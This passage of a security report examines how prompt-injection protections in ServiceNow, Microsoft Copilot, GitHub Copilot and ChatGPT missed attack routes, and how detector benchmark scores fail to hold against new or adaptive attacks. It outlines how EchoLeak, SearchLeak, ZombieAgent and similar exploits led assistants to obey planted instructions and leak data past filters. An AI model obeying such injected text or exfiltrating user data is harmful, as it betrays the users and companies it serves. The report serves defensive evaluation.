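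The timing of a block matters because an agent can do harm before anyone sees its reply. Snyder explains that Guardian checks a request while the main model is working on it and, if set to block, withholds the result from the user. This is enough for a feature that only writes summaries, but an agent might already have changed a record unless the software waits for the check to finish. ServiceNow gives an example in which Guardian detects an offensive message at the first step and stops the workflow. This suggests Guardian can intervene before an agent acts, but in Costello's test the hostile text arrived only when an agent read the ticket.

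Guardian's logs from the test could narrow this down. If they recorded a detection, the detector worked and the failure came afterwards. If they didn't, the logs alone couldn't show whether the detector missed the text or never received it. Repeating the test now might not help, because the detector may have changed. ServiceNow's documentation from July 2025 describes Guardian as built on the company's own small language model, which is not one of the two models listed on its undated model card.

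This may or may not, therefore, have been false assurance about the route. If the detector never received the ticket, an administrator who trusted the setting was wrong about which text Guardian inspected. If Guardian was only logging, she may have been right about the text but wrongly assumed that Guardian would stop any attack it detected. Customers can put powerful tools under supervision and separate their teams without knowing which explanation is correct, since both measures limit the damage in either case. ServiceNow would need to know in order to fix Guardian.

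## Other public cases in which an active protection missed a route

It is unclear from Costello's account whether ServiceNow's Guardian examined the hostile ticket. For several other products, the public record is clearer about what an active protection examined and what it missed. The vendor builds in most of these protections and keeps them on, so customers have no switch for them. A customer who has heard of them can still overestimate what they cover.

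### Separate controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails, files and meetings. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked if Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question.

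*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three controls that were active at the time: a detector that scored incoming material for injected text, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's replies, and a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a browser may load images and other material. The detector missed the email because the email read like an ordinary business request. The filter didn't recognise every format in which a link can be written. The content security policy blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft service that could contact them.

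Only the link filter and the browser policy had gaps in coverage. The detector scanned the right text but misclassified it, as Anthropic's probes sometimes did.

Three layers of protection can be much stronger than one. If each control stops 90% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But the link filter and the browser policy follow fixed rules, so a gap in either is there on every attempt. Once an attacker has found both gaps, only the detector is left, and one attempt in ten gets through. The browser policy would still have helped if it had worked, because the attacker would then have needed the employee to click a link.

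Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. EchoLeak affected a real product, and Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw.

Microsoft has since developed a setting that deals with the email route more directly, by keeping emails from outside senders out of the material Copilot uses (Microsoft, 2026). This is a capability restriction, so it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. However, a facilities office that turned it on could no longer ask Copilot to summarise emails from its suppliers. The setting is off by default. Microsoft planned a preview for June 2026 and has moved the start of general release from January to June 2027.

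The policy identifies outside emails by their sender. The notice doesn't explain what happens when a colleague forwards a supplier's message, which then has an internal sender.

The policy also wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak, a flaw that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search feature in the business version of Copilot. It began with a link to Microsoft's own site that carried a request, which Copilot treated as the user's own. The attack has features of both direct and indirect injection, because an outsider wrote the text but it entered through the user's prompt. A protection that inspects only emails and documents wouldn't check there.

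Two controls on Copilot's output were active, and both failed in ways that resemble earlier cases. One made any web code in a reply harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser began displaying the reply before then. A late check is also one possible explanation for Costello's result at ServiceNow. The other control, the browser policy, again allowed a Microsoft service that could contact outside sites. This service differed from the one in EchoLeak, which suggests that Microsoft had not removed this type of gap from the policy a year earlier.

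The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak a public identifier on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. Microsoft has patched it. Varonis advises companies to check whether each site on such a list can fetch material from elsewhere, and to clean up replies as the browser displays them.

### GitHub Copilot's agents and excluded files

A protection can also fail to cover features that the vendor adds later. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant, separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its content exclusion setting lets an administrator list files that Copilot should ignore, such as those containing passwords. The setting doesn't detect prompt injection, but it can limit what an injected instruction could reach. When GitHub (2024) made the setting generally available in November 2024, it covered code completion and chat. Copilot would make no suggestions in an excluded file and wouldn't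 use its contents for suggestions or answers elsewhere.

GitHub has since added agents that can open files and change code on their own. In April 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* warned that exclusion didn't work in Copilot's command-line tool, its cloud-based coding agent, or agent mode in code editors. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says the cloud agent "can see and update excluded files". An administrator who had set up exclusions in 2024 would have seen the same list of files on the same settings page, while developers began to use tools that didn't apply it.

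The gap has narrowed since then. By 25 August 2026, GitHub had dropped the cloud agent from its warning, although removing a warning is weaker evidence of support than an announcement. On 2 September, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that the command-line tool and the Copilot app now apply exclusions. The announcement doesn't mention agent mode in code editors, which GitHub's documentation listed as unsupported in late August, so the agent in the editor may still have been able to use excluded files.

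GitHub discloses these limits, but an administrator could easily miss them. GitHub lists Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, as supported in its overview of the feature, but states in a note below the list that the chat's Edit and Agent modes are not supported. It also mentions gaps for files on remote systems and for symbolic links, which are shortcuts to files stored elsewhere.

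GitHub also suggests a test in which the administrator opens an excluded file, asks Copilot Chat to explain it, and checks that Copilot can't use the file to answer. This is a useful test of ordinary chat, but passing it there doesn't show whether agent mode can read the same file.

A reply on Microsoft's public forum, Tech Community, recommends keeping secrets out of the working directory: "If a developer can read a file, an agent potentially can too." This is sound advice because it doesn't depend on which Copilot features respect the setting. The same reply suggests adding secret files to .gitignore, which lists files for the version-control system to leave out. This helps keep them out of the shared repository, but they stay on the developer's disk, where a local agent may be able to read them.

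### A repair to ChatGPT and the attack that got round it

In September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An attacker could use indirect injection to make the agent send a user's private data out from OpenAI's servers. According to SecurityBrief, Radware had reported the flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI had fixed it by early September.

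Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a fix OpenAI made after attacks got ChatGPT to add private data to a web address and then open it. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, so it would open an address exactly as given or not at all. On 26 September, about three weeks after the fix, Radware reported another attack, also called ZombieAgent, that got data out without altering any address. OpenAI's restriction still worked as designed, but it covered only one way of putting data into a web request.

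OpenAI had also limited how ChatGPT could combine its memory, which stores information about the user between chats, with connected services such as Gmail. The limit applied when ChatGPT used a connected service before its memory, but not in the reverse order, so Radware was able to keep hostile instructions active from one chat to the next. This resembles second-order injection, except that the stored text later harms the same user rather than someone else.

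OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, but Radware's timeline doesn't describe the change. A summary by the news aggregator Particle, *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, reports that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links found in emails, with some exceptions. If that is right, the new rule is broader in one respect, because it depends on where a link came from and so could stop attacks that hide data in ways nobody has thought of yet. But it wouldn't cover a link in a shared document, and Radware warns that any source ChatGPT can read may contain hostile text.

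Radware sells security products and was recruiting customers to test one for AI agents. Bugcrowd, the service through which Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI, reproduced it, so the finding doesn't rest on Radware's word alone. Radware's broader claim that attackers are already exploiting the blind spot such agents create is less well supported (Radware, 2026). The press release gives no example, and its closing legal notice lists the claim among its "forward-looking statements".

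### Reprompt and the limits of "patched"

In January 2026, Varonis disclosed Reprompt, a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Copilot had a safeguard that could remove private data from a web request before sending it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that the safeguard applied only to the first request, so later requests could carry the data out. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check for speed, which is plausible, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it.

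Like OpenAI's rule about web addresses, this safeguard covered one form of a leak and missed another that led to the same harm, though only OpenAI's rule was a repair for an earlier attack.

Microsoft patched Reprompt, and Varonis correctly told readers that the attack didn't affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. A business customer might have concluded that the extra protections in the business version blocked this kind of attack. Five months later, SearchLeak got into the business version in the same way, through a link that carried a request. Varonis's researchers wrote that they were surprised it worked there.

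Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began with a single click on a link. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, before it published Reprompt, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. For about seven months, anyone who took the Reprompt patch to mean that links opening Copilot were safe would have been wrong.

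### Copilot and confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot also had a similar-looking failure in early 2026, but it was an ordinary software defect. Companies can label emails and documents as confidential and set a policy to stop Copilot from processing them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot still used labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported this on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

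When the policy works, Copilot doesn't reveal what a labelled email contains. Office 365 for IT Pros tested this after the fix by sending a confidential message about an invented project and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content.

Microsoft said the failure didn't let anyone see anything they weren't already allowed to see, according to Ada Derana, a news site that carried a BBC report on the failure. This may well be accurate, since the users had written the affected emails themselves. But it doesn't address the purpose of the policy, which was to keep labelled emails away from Copilot even when the user was allowed to read them.

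An administrator who believed that the policy covered sent emails had understood it correctly. The software didn't do what Microsoft intended, and she couldn't have learned that from the documentation. GitHub's content exclusion, by contrast, worked as documented, and an administrator who thought that it covered every agent could have corrected her mistake by reading GitHub's notes.

EchoLeak is harder to classify. The link filter removed links in the formats it was built to recognise, which suggests a gap in coverage. But Microsoft presumably wanted it to remove every outside link, and by that standard it was defective. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a security flaw and patched it, whereas ServiceNow called the behaviour in Costello's test intended. Whether customers had false assurance therefore doesn't depend on whether the vendor calls the problem a flaw or a limitation. The vendor's choice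 does affect what customers can expect next, because vendors usually patch flaws but may leave customers to manage limitations.

| Case | What was on | What it covered | What it missed | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Detector, link filter, browser policy | Incoming text, links in replies, browser connections | Some link formats; an allowed service that could contact other sites | Fixed on Microsoft's servers, May 2025 |
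| SearchLeak | Clean-up of replies, browser policy | Finished replies, browser connections | Replies still being written; another allowed service | Patched, June 2026 |
| GitHub content exclusion | List of excluded files | Code completion and chat | Agents added later | Extended to the app and command line, September 2026 |
| ZombieAgent | Ban on altering web addresses | Data added to an address | Leaks that needed no altered address | Fixed, December 2025; reportedly limited links from emails |
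| Reprompt | Safeguard on web requests | The first request | Later requests | Patched, by January 2026 |
| Confidential labels (defect) | Policy on labelled emails | All labelled emails, by design | Sent Items and Drafts, through a code error | Fix rolling out, February 2026 |

### How common these gaps are

Disclosed cases can't show how common these gaps are. Security researchers publish an attack when it gets past a protection and have little reason to write about attacks that fail. They also choose which products to study. Varonis found three of the flaws described here and Radware found two. All five were in Copilot or ChatGPT, which may reflect the popularity of those assistants more than any special weakness. To estimate how common the gaps are, someone would need to select a range of products without knowing the results in advance, test every route into each, and publish every result,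 including the protections that held.

It is also hard to tell how often attackers use the gaps. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and Varonis saw none for CoSnitch. But only the vendor could count the victims of an attack like ZombieAgent. Radware points out that such an attack happens entirely on OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own security logs would contain no trace of it.

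## Why a detector's test score stops holding when attacks change

A laboratory test can measure how often a detector fails because the tester knows which inputs are attacks and can count the misses. A set of disclosed attacks can't provide that measurement. But the resulting detection rate, such as 95% of attacks caught, applies only to the attacks in the test and the threshold the tester used. The same detector may miss nearly all attacks of another kind.

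### A threshold chosen on one kind of attack

Developers often choose a threshold by running harmless text through the detector and finding the score that only 1% of that text exceeds. The software then applies this threshold to all later text, including kinds the developer never tried.

The 1% is the rate of false alarms, and developers have good reason to keep it low. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which Prompt Guard 2, a free detector from Meta, scores every result that a tool returns to an agent. If the detector flags a result, the software replaces all of it with a short notice. In the facilities office, one false alarm could hide a whole morning's tickets from the assistant. At a rate of 1%, an agent that makes 30 tool calls would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

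In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how well such a threshold carries over to other attacks, using ProtectAI-v2, a detector from the security company Protect AI, and the larger and smaller versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary typed prompts and kept it fixed while testing other kinds of input. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed.

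| Kind of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions hidden in documents that change the model's task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

Biswas attributes the strong jailbreak results to the developers having built the detectors to catch much the same kind of text. The last row is more relevant to the facilities office, because the supplier's text arrives inside a ticket.

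False-alarm rates also drifted from the 1% target. At its frozen threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless documents but only 30.7% of those with a task-changing instruction. A flagged document was therefore slightly less likely to contain such an attack than an unflagged one.

The detectors seem to react more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction. An instruction to reply in another language contains nothing harmful, but it is an injection if a third party put it in a document the user only wanted summarised. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. A supplier's request to mark a ticket as urgent could look just as harmless.

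A new threshold wouldn't fix these three detectors. When Biswas reset it on harmless documents to bring false alarms back to 1%, each detector missed at least 96% of the task-changing instructions because it scored attacks and harmless documents so similarly.

Biswas also used a general-purpose language model as a detector, and its problem would be easier to fix. At its frozen threshold, it missed about 80% of the task-changing instructions and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. But it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document 91% of the time, so its operator could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks with few extra false alarms.

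The samples are small. Biswas used 150 task-changing instructions, so the true rates behind the 69% figures could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 77%. All the documents came from one benchmark, BIPIA, and most of the instructions changed the form of a reply rather than making an agent take an action.

The detectors missed 53% to 84% of typed attacks even before Biswas changed the kind of attack. ProtectAI-v2's miss rate rose only from 55% on typed injections to 69% on task-changing instructions in documents. The change of attack therefore explains only part of the failure, since the detectors were already weak at the thresholds Biswas set.

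### Missed attacks with near-zero scores

An operator might hope that missed attacks at least score close to the threshold, so that a person could review the borderline cases. To check this, Biswas defines a measure called severity:

S = average of (1 − p) over all missed attacks

S is the average of 1 − p over the attacks a detector missed, where p is the detector's attack score, from 0 to 1. A missed attack that scored 0.4 contributes 0.6 to the average, and one that scored near zero contributes almost 1. Wherever a detector had missed at least ten attacks of one kind, S was 0.99 or higher, so their attack scores averaged 0.01 or less. A reviewer who looked only at borderline scores would not have seen these attacks.

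The usual check on a detector's scores can overlook this problem. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often inputs are attacks. For example, about 20% of the inputs that score 0.2 should be attacks. To measure this, a tester sorts all inputs into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its share of attacks. The pooled calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more.

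Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks. The detector catches three and gives each of the other seven a score of 0.005, so it misses 70% of the attacks, and severity is 1 − 0.005 = 0.995. Each miss is one ten-thousandth of the inputs and can be wrong by at most 1, so the seven together can add at most 7 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0007 to the pooled calibration error. With ten times as many harmless inputs, that maximum would fall to about 0.00007, while severity would stay the same.

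The pooled figure is correct. In this example, a low score does mean that an attack is unlikely, since only about 7 in 10,000 low-scoring inputs are attacks. But attacks make up just 10 in 10,000 of all inputs, so the operator learns little more from the detector than they could have assumed without it.

The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a similar problem with documents containing scams and misinformation. Its pooled calibration error was 0.062, which Biswas says would pass a standard audit. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, so their average score was only about 0.09. The detector still caught 78% of them because Biswas had set its threshold at 0.004. At 0.5, a common default, it would have missed at least four in five, because with such a low average, fewer than one in five could have scored 0.5 or higher.

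Severity (S) is also less informative when the threshold is low, because a missed attack always scores below the threshold, so S can't be lower than 1 minus the threshold. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, that alone puts S above 0.996. Biswas answers that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007 on average. This partly answers the objection, but the miss rates are better evidence against these detectors than the severity figures.

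Biswas then tested the hidden instructions on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with no other defence in place. About 41% worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller. The attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. Leading models would resist far more of the attacks.

### Testing on datasets the detector has never seen

The usual way of testing a detector can produce a misleadingly high score, even if the developer does nothing improper. The developer combines several datasets of attacks and harmless text, trains the detector on most of the examples, and tests it on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares this with a stricter method, which trains the detector on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats the process for each dataset.

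Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. The classifiers took a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an input, so a badly chosen threshold can't lower it.

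A classifier built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model had an AUC of 0.996 when tested the usual way, on examples from the same datasets it was trained on. When tested on datasets left out of training, its AUC fell to 0.912. Given one attack and one harmless input, the classifier went from ranking them wrongly about one time in 250 to about one time in 11. Fomin found drops of 8 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

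One likely reason a detector's score drops when attacks change is that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. If every email from the Enron corpus is harmless, a classifier can do well by recognising Enron emails, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin showed that another classifier could identify the dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. That result doesn't prove the shortcut causes the drop. AUC barely changed when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

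The averages also mask large differences between models. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, out of training, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks, while the same method applied to a small Qwen model caught none.

Fomin also tested two guardrails that companies use in production, Prompt Guard 2 and Meta's Llama Guard. Both accept only plain text and can't represent the descriptions of the tools an agent may call. Fomin therefore left their results blank for one category of attacks on agents. A buyer who saw only an overall score might not realise that it excluded this category.

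Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, so Fomin has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of general-purpose guardrails. The main result is easier to trust because it counts against Fomin's own classifiers and the code is public. The point about tool descriptions is narrower than it may sound, because Prompt Guard 2 can still scan the text that a tool returns.

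### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool results

In October 2026, Liu tested that ability in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu replayed the tool calls needed for each task in two simulated workplaces for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model, so the tool results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in places an outsider could control, such as a product name that a seller writes, and ran 15 detectors on the results. Liu also used BIPIA as a third test.

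For each test, Liu reset every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs. This favours the detectors, because a company would have to choose its threshold in advance. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
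| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. A company that chose it for its BIPIA score would have had almost no protection against AgentDojo's attacks. Liu reset the detectors' thresholds for each test, so fixed thresholds can't explain the difference.

Training data at least partly explains why the score didn't hold. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu's BIPIA test used only attacks that weren't in those examples, but they appeared in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the nine it had never seen, so training on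 an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard catch it inside a tool result.

Horizon-Labs did best on both simulated workplaces, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the three tests. Its developers had trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool results, where an agent encounters them. Only Horizon-Labs and one other detector had enough public information for Liu to check, so the explanation may not hold for the other 13.

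PIGuard also produced many false alarms. It gave the highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. At its default threshold, it would have interrupted 59.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

False-alarm rates carried over between the two workplaces much better than detection rates did. A detector that flagged many harmless results in one usually did so in the other. This helps customers, who can measure false alarms on their own tool results without writing any attacks. The facilities office could run last month's tickets through a detector and count how many it flags, as long as someone checks that those tickets were harmless.

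Liu tested only detectors that anyone can download, though some require accepting a licence. The figures therefore don't show how well Amazon's, Microsoft's or ServiceNow's protections would do. Real tool results are also messier than simulated ones.

### False alarms that a high score conceals

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, concentrated on harmless text. They tested seven detectors at fixed thresholds, including three that they trained themselves, each five times. Their headline measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged):

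F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on text like its training data, where it flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. They then tested it on 872 harmless prompts from public sources, all of which mentioned subjects such as security or instructions, and it flagged 31% of them. Most of these false alarms had very high scores, so raising the threshold slightly would not have removed them.

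Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, but no detector could keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of these harmless prompts. Training on extra harmless examples that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained.

Attack detection could also fail in one subject area and work in others. Another of their detectors caught more than 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms, but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms. The 43.5% figure varied considerably between training runs. A single average over the four subjects would have hidden the problem from a company whose agents write code.

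Shire and Kim chose the 872 prompts to provoke false alarms, so a normal office would get far fewer false alarms. It would still get some, such as the one triggered by the employee's note asking the office to ignore her last ticket. If staff complain, an administrator may raise the threshold or switch from blocking to logging. Either change lets more attacks through while the settings page still shows the protection as on.

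### Attackers who revise their attacks

Fomin, Liu, and Shire and Kim all used static attacks, which come from a fixed collection and don't change when they fail. An adaptive attacker revises an attack in response to the defence. Liu therefore describes the study's detection rates as upper bounds.

Biswas added a small adaptive test to the static ones. Automatically rewriting 91 attacks raised the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model from 59% to 99%, but it also weakened the attacks. Only 15% of the versions Biswas selected to evade this detector still worked on a small language model, compared with 38.5% of the originals. The detector therefore made the attacker's job harder, even though it caught almost none of the rewritten attacks.

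Adaptive attacks had already defeated defences with much better test results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change how the software presents the text to try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

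That study tested a version of Spotlighting that marks text with special symbols. Microsoft's setting re-encodes the text instead, so the 95% figure doesn't directly apply to it.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, however much effort that took. Few suppliers would go to such trouble to move a ticket up a queue. The assumption is more realistic when the target is an agent that can make payments or read a company's private files.

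### How far the leading models have come

Test scores for the models themselves also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Anthropic model on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that some test cases remain much harder than others even after repeated attempts. But a buyer who saw only the 4.7% would still badly underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

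The choice of attacks also affects the score. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded, about a tenth of its single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. The competition counted every attempt, including participants' early failures, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong.

Newer models do much better. Attacks on Opus 5 succeed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, and Schneier quotes a rate of 0.2% for a single attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser.

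The 0% and the 2.0% come from different tests, but they may not be far apart. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent might meet, a 0% result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of those situations.

By autumn 2026, attacks that had worked in the public competition rarely worked against the strongest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of them succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). On that evidence alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that the problem was close to solved.

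Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested the models with a new automated attacker, which could try up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios and learn from its failures. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after 320. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 34% and 10%. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in only 1% of scenarios after 320 tries, so a company that builds on one of them depends much more on its other protections.

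The researchers turned off the protections that Google normally puts around its Gemini models, so these figures describe the models alone. In a small separate test with the protections on, the attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That test used different scenarios and a different attacking model, so we can't tell from it how much the protections contributed.

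The attacker's goals were also mostly harmless. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to get the agent to record someone's blood pressure. The researchers chose such goals because a model may refuse a plainly malicious request even after it has been fooled into treating the text as an instruction. Gemini 4 Argon eventually did what the attacker wanted in 34% of scenarios, but this figure doesn't show how often an attacker could make it steal data. It may be a better estimate of the risk in the facilities office, where marking a ticket as urgent looks like routine work.

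Real attackers may get less practice. A supplier who files 320 hostile tickets would probably attract attention, and might learn only whether each ticket moved up the queue. But a determined attacker could practice on another copy of the same product, where nobody is watching.

### Reading a single quoted score

The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 99% of jailbreaks in Biswas's test and 37% of injections in Shire and Kim's main test. In Liu's study, it caught 69% of AgentDojo's attacks and 10% of BIPIA's. The vendor of a product that uses this detector could accurately quote any of these figures. The thresholds also differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, which a buyer who sees only one of them can't know.

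A vendor that quotes a 99% test score without naming the attacks has therefore told the facilities office very little about how the detector would handle its supplier's ticket. The detection rates in the coverage arithmetic also depend on the inputs, so the hypothetical company's 60% for documents would change with the documents.

A low score on a test with a fixed set of attacks is more informative than a high one. PIGuard missed 98% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and those attacks are public, so an attacker could get past it by reusing them. A high score shows that the detector stops the attacks in the test, but it is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who keeps revising their attacks.

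Even a good score against adaptive attacks goes out of date. Gemini 4 Argon held out in at least 99% of scenarios after 150 tries when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack. The figure fell to 87% when Gemini 4 Argon also ran the attack. The model under attack was the same in both tests, so a vendor's published score can become too optimistic just because attackers get a better model.

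## How names and status labels shape what users think is protected

Few administrators see a detection rate for the protection they switch on. They see its name, a switch and perhaps a sentence of explanation. Vendors usually name such a setting after its goal, so a name like "prompt injection protection" doesn't show where the software looks for attacks. The switch also shows only "on", whichever routes are covered. A head of facilities, for example, sees the same setting whether the detector reads supplier tickets or never receives them. The exceptions are usually on a documentation page, which she has little reason to open when nothing in the settings suggests a gap.

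### Promises and warnings about ServiceNow's Guardian

ServiceNow's staff sound more confident about Guardian in posts to customers than the company does in its reference documentation. In *Configuring Now Assist Guardian*, Sharon_Barnes, a ServiceNow employee, writes that customers can block prompt injection attacks "before they ever reach your users or your data" and that "the peace of mind is worth it". In *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, another employee, MdKamranA, describes the aim as detection that is "precise enough to trust".

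ServiceNow warns on its reference page that Guardian "may not identify every prompt injection attempt in some cases", and it had published the same warning by July 2025. But the warning is missing from the instructions page for the toggle, where ServiceNow offers to protect "all generative AI interactions", so an administrator could follow the instructions without seeing the warning.

Barnes's promise also depends on settings she explains later in the same post. She advises most customers to start by logging attacks without blocking them. Even with blocking on, hostile text can reach the model before Guardian's check finishes.

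The severity levels are also easy to misread. "Low" is the most protective because Guardian then flags even slight signs of an attack, while at "High" it flags only the most certain cases. Barnes warns that this is counterintuitive. On Amazon Bedrock, "High" is the strongest level, so an administrator who moves from one product to the other could choose the weakest protection while trying to choose the strongest.

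MdKamranA describes the detector as having two layers. The second model examines only text that the first has flagged, so it can cancel a false alarm but can't catch an attack that the first missed, although the description might suggest that it does. MdKamranA also says that each Now Assist service can exclude text classed as irrelevant from Guardian's checks. The post presents this as a way to reduce noise and doesn't list what the services exclude.

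Even a careful reader of ServiceNow's documentation might not learn whether Guardian blocks attacks by default, because its pages disagree. The reference page and one version of the toggle's page give logging as the default. Another version, dated 12 March 2026, gives "block and log" for most features, although its screenshot shows "Log the output" selected. Administrators would do better to check the setting than rely on these pages.

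An administrator who was turning on the protection asked in ServiceNow's community forum what counts as a malicious prompt, and whether an employee asking the chatbot for a colleague's home address would qualify. The administrator had tried to work this out from the logs but found them hard to read. One reply listed introductory videos, and the other said the videos should help.

The confusion is understandable, because ServiceNow's definition of prompt injection includes attempts to "expose restricted information". But a plain request for an address doesn't try to override the model's instructions, and the normal protection is to limit which records the employee can read. The administrator's example was also something a user types, and nobody in the exchange mentioned text that arrives in a stored record.

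Some customers do look further. Under Barnes's post, a reader named Daniel Oderbolz asked whether ServiceNow planned to separate data from instructions.

### Private browsing and the padlock

Web browsers have had protective labels for much longer than AI products, and researchers have measured what people take them to mean. Private browsing, for example, stops a browser from recording the pages someone visits, but it doesn't hide those visits from the websites, the internet provider, or an employer whose network the person is using.

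In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) asked 460 people in the United States about an imaginary browser called Onyx. Each person saw one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve came from real browsers, and the researchers wrote the thirteenth as a deliberately vague control. Participants then judged what would happen in 20 situations. The table shows how many overestimated the protection.

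| Mistaken belief about private mode | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Google can't link searches to a user who is logged in | 56.3% |
| Websites can't estimate the user's location | 40.2% |
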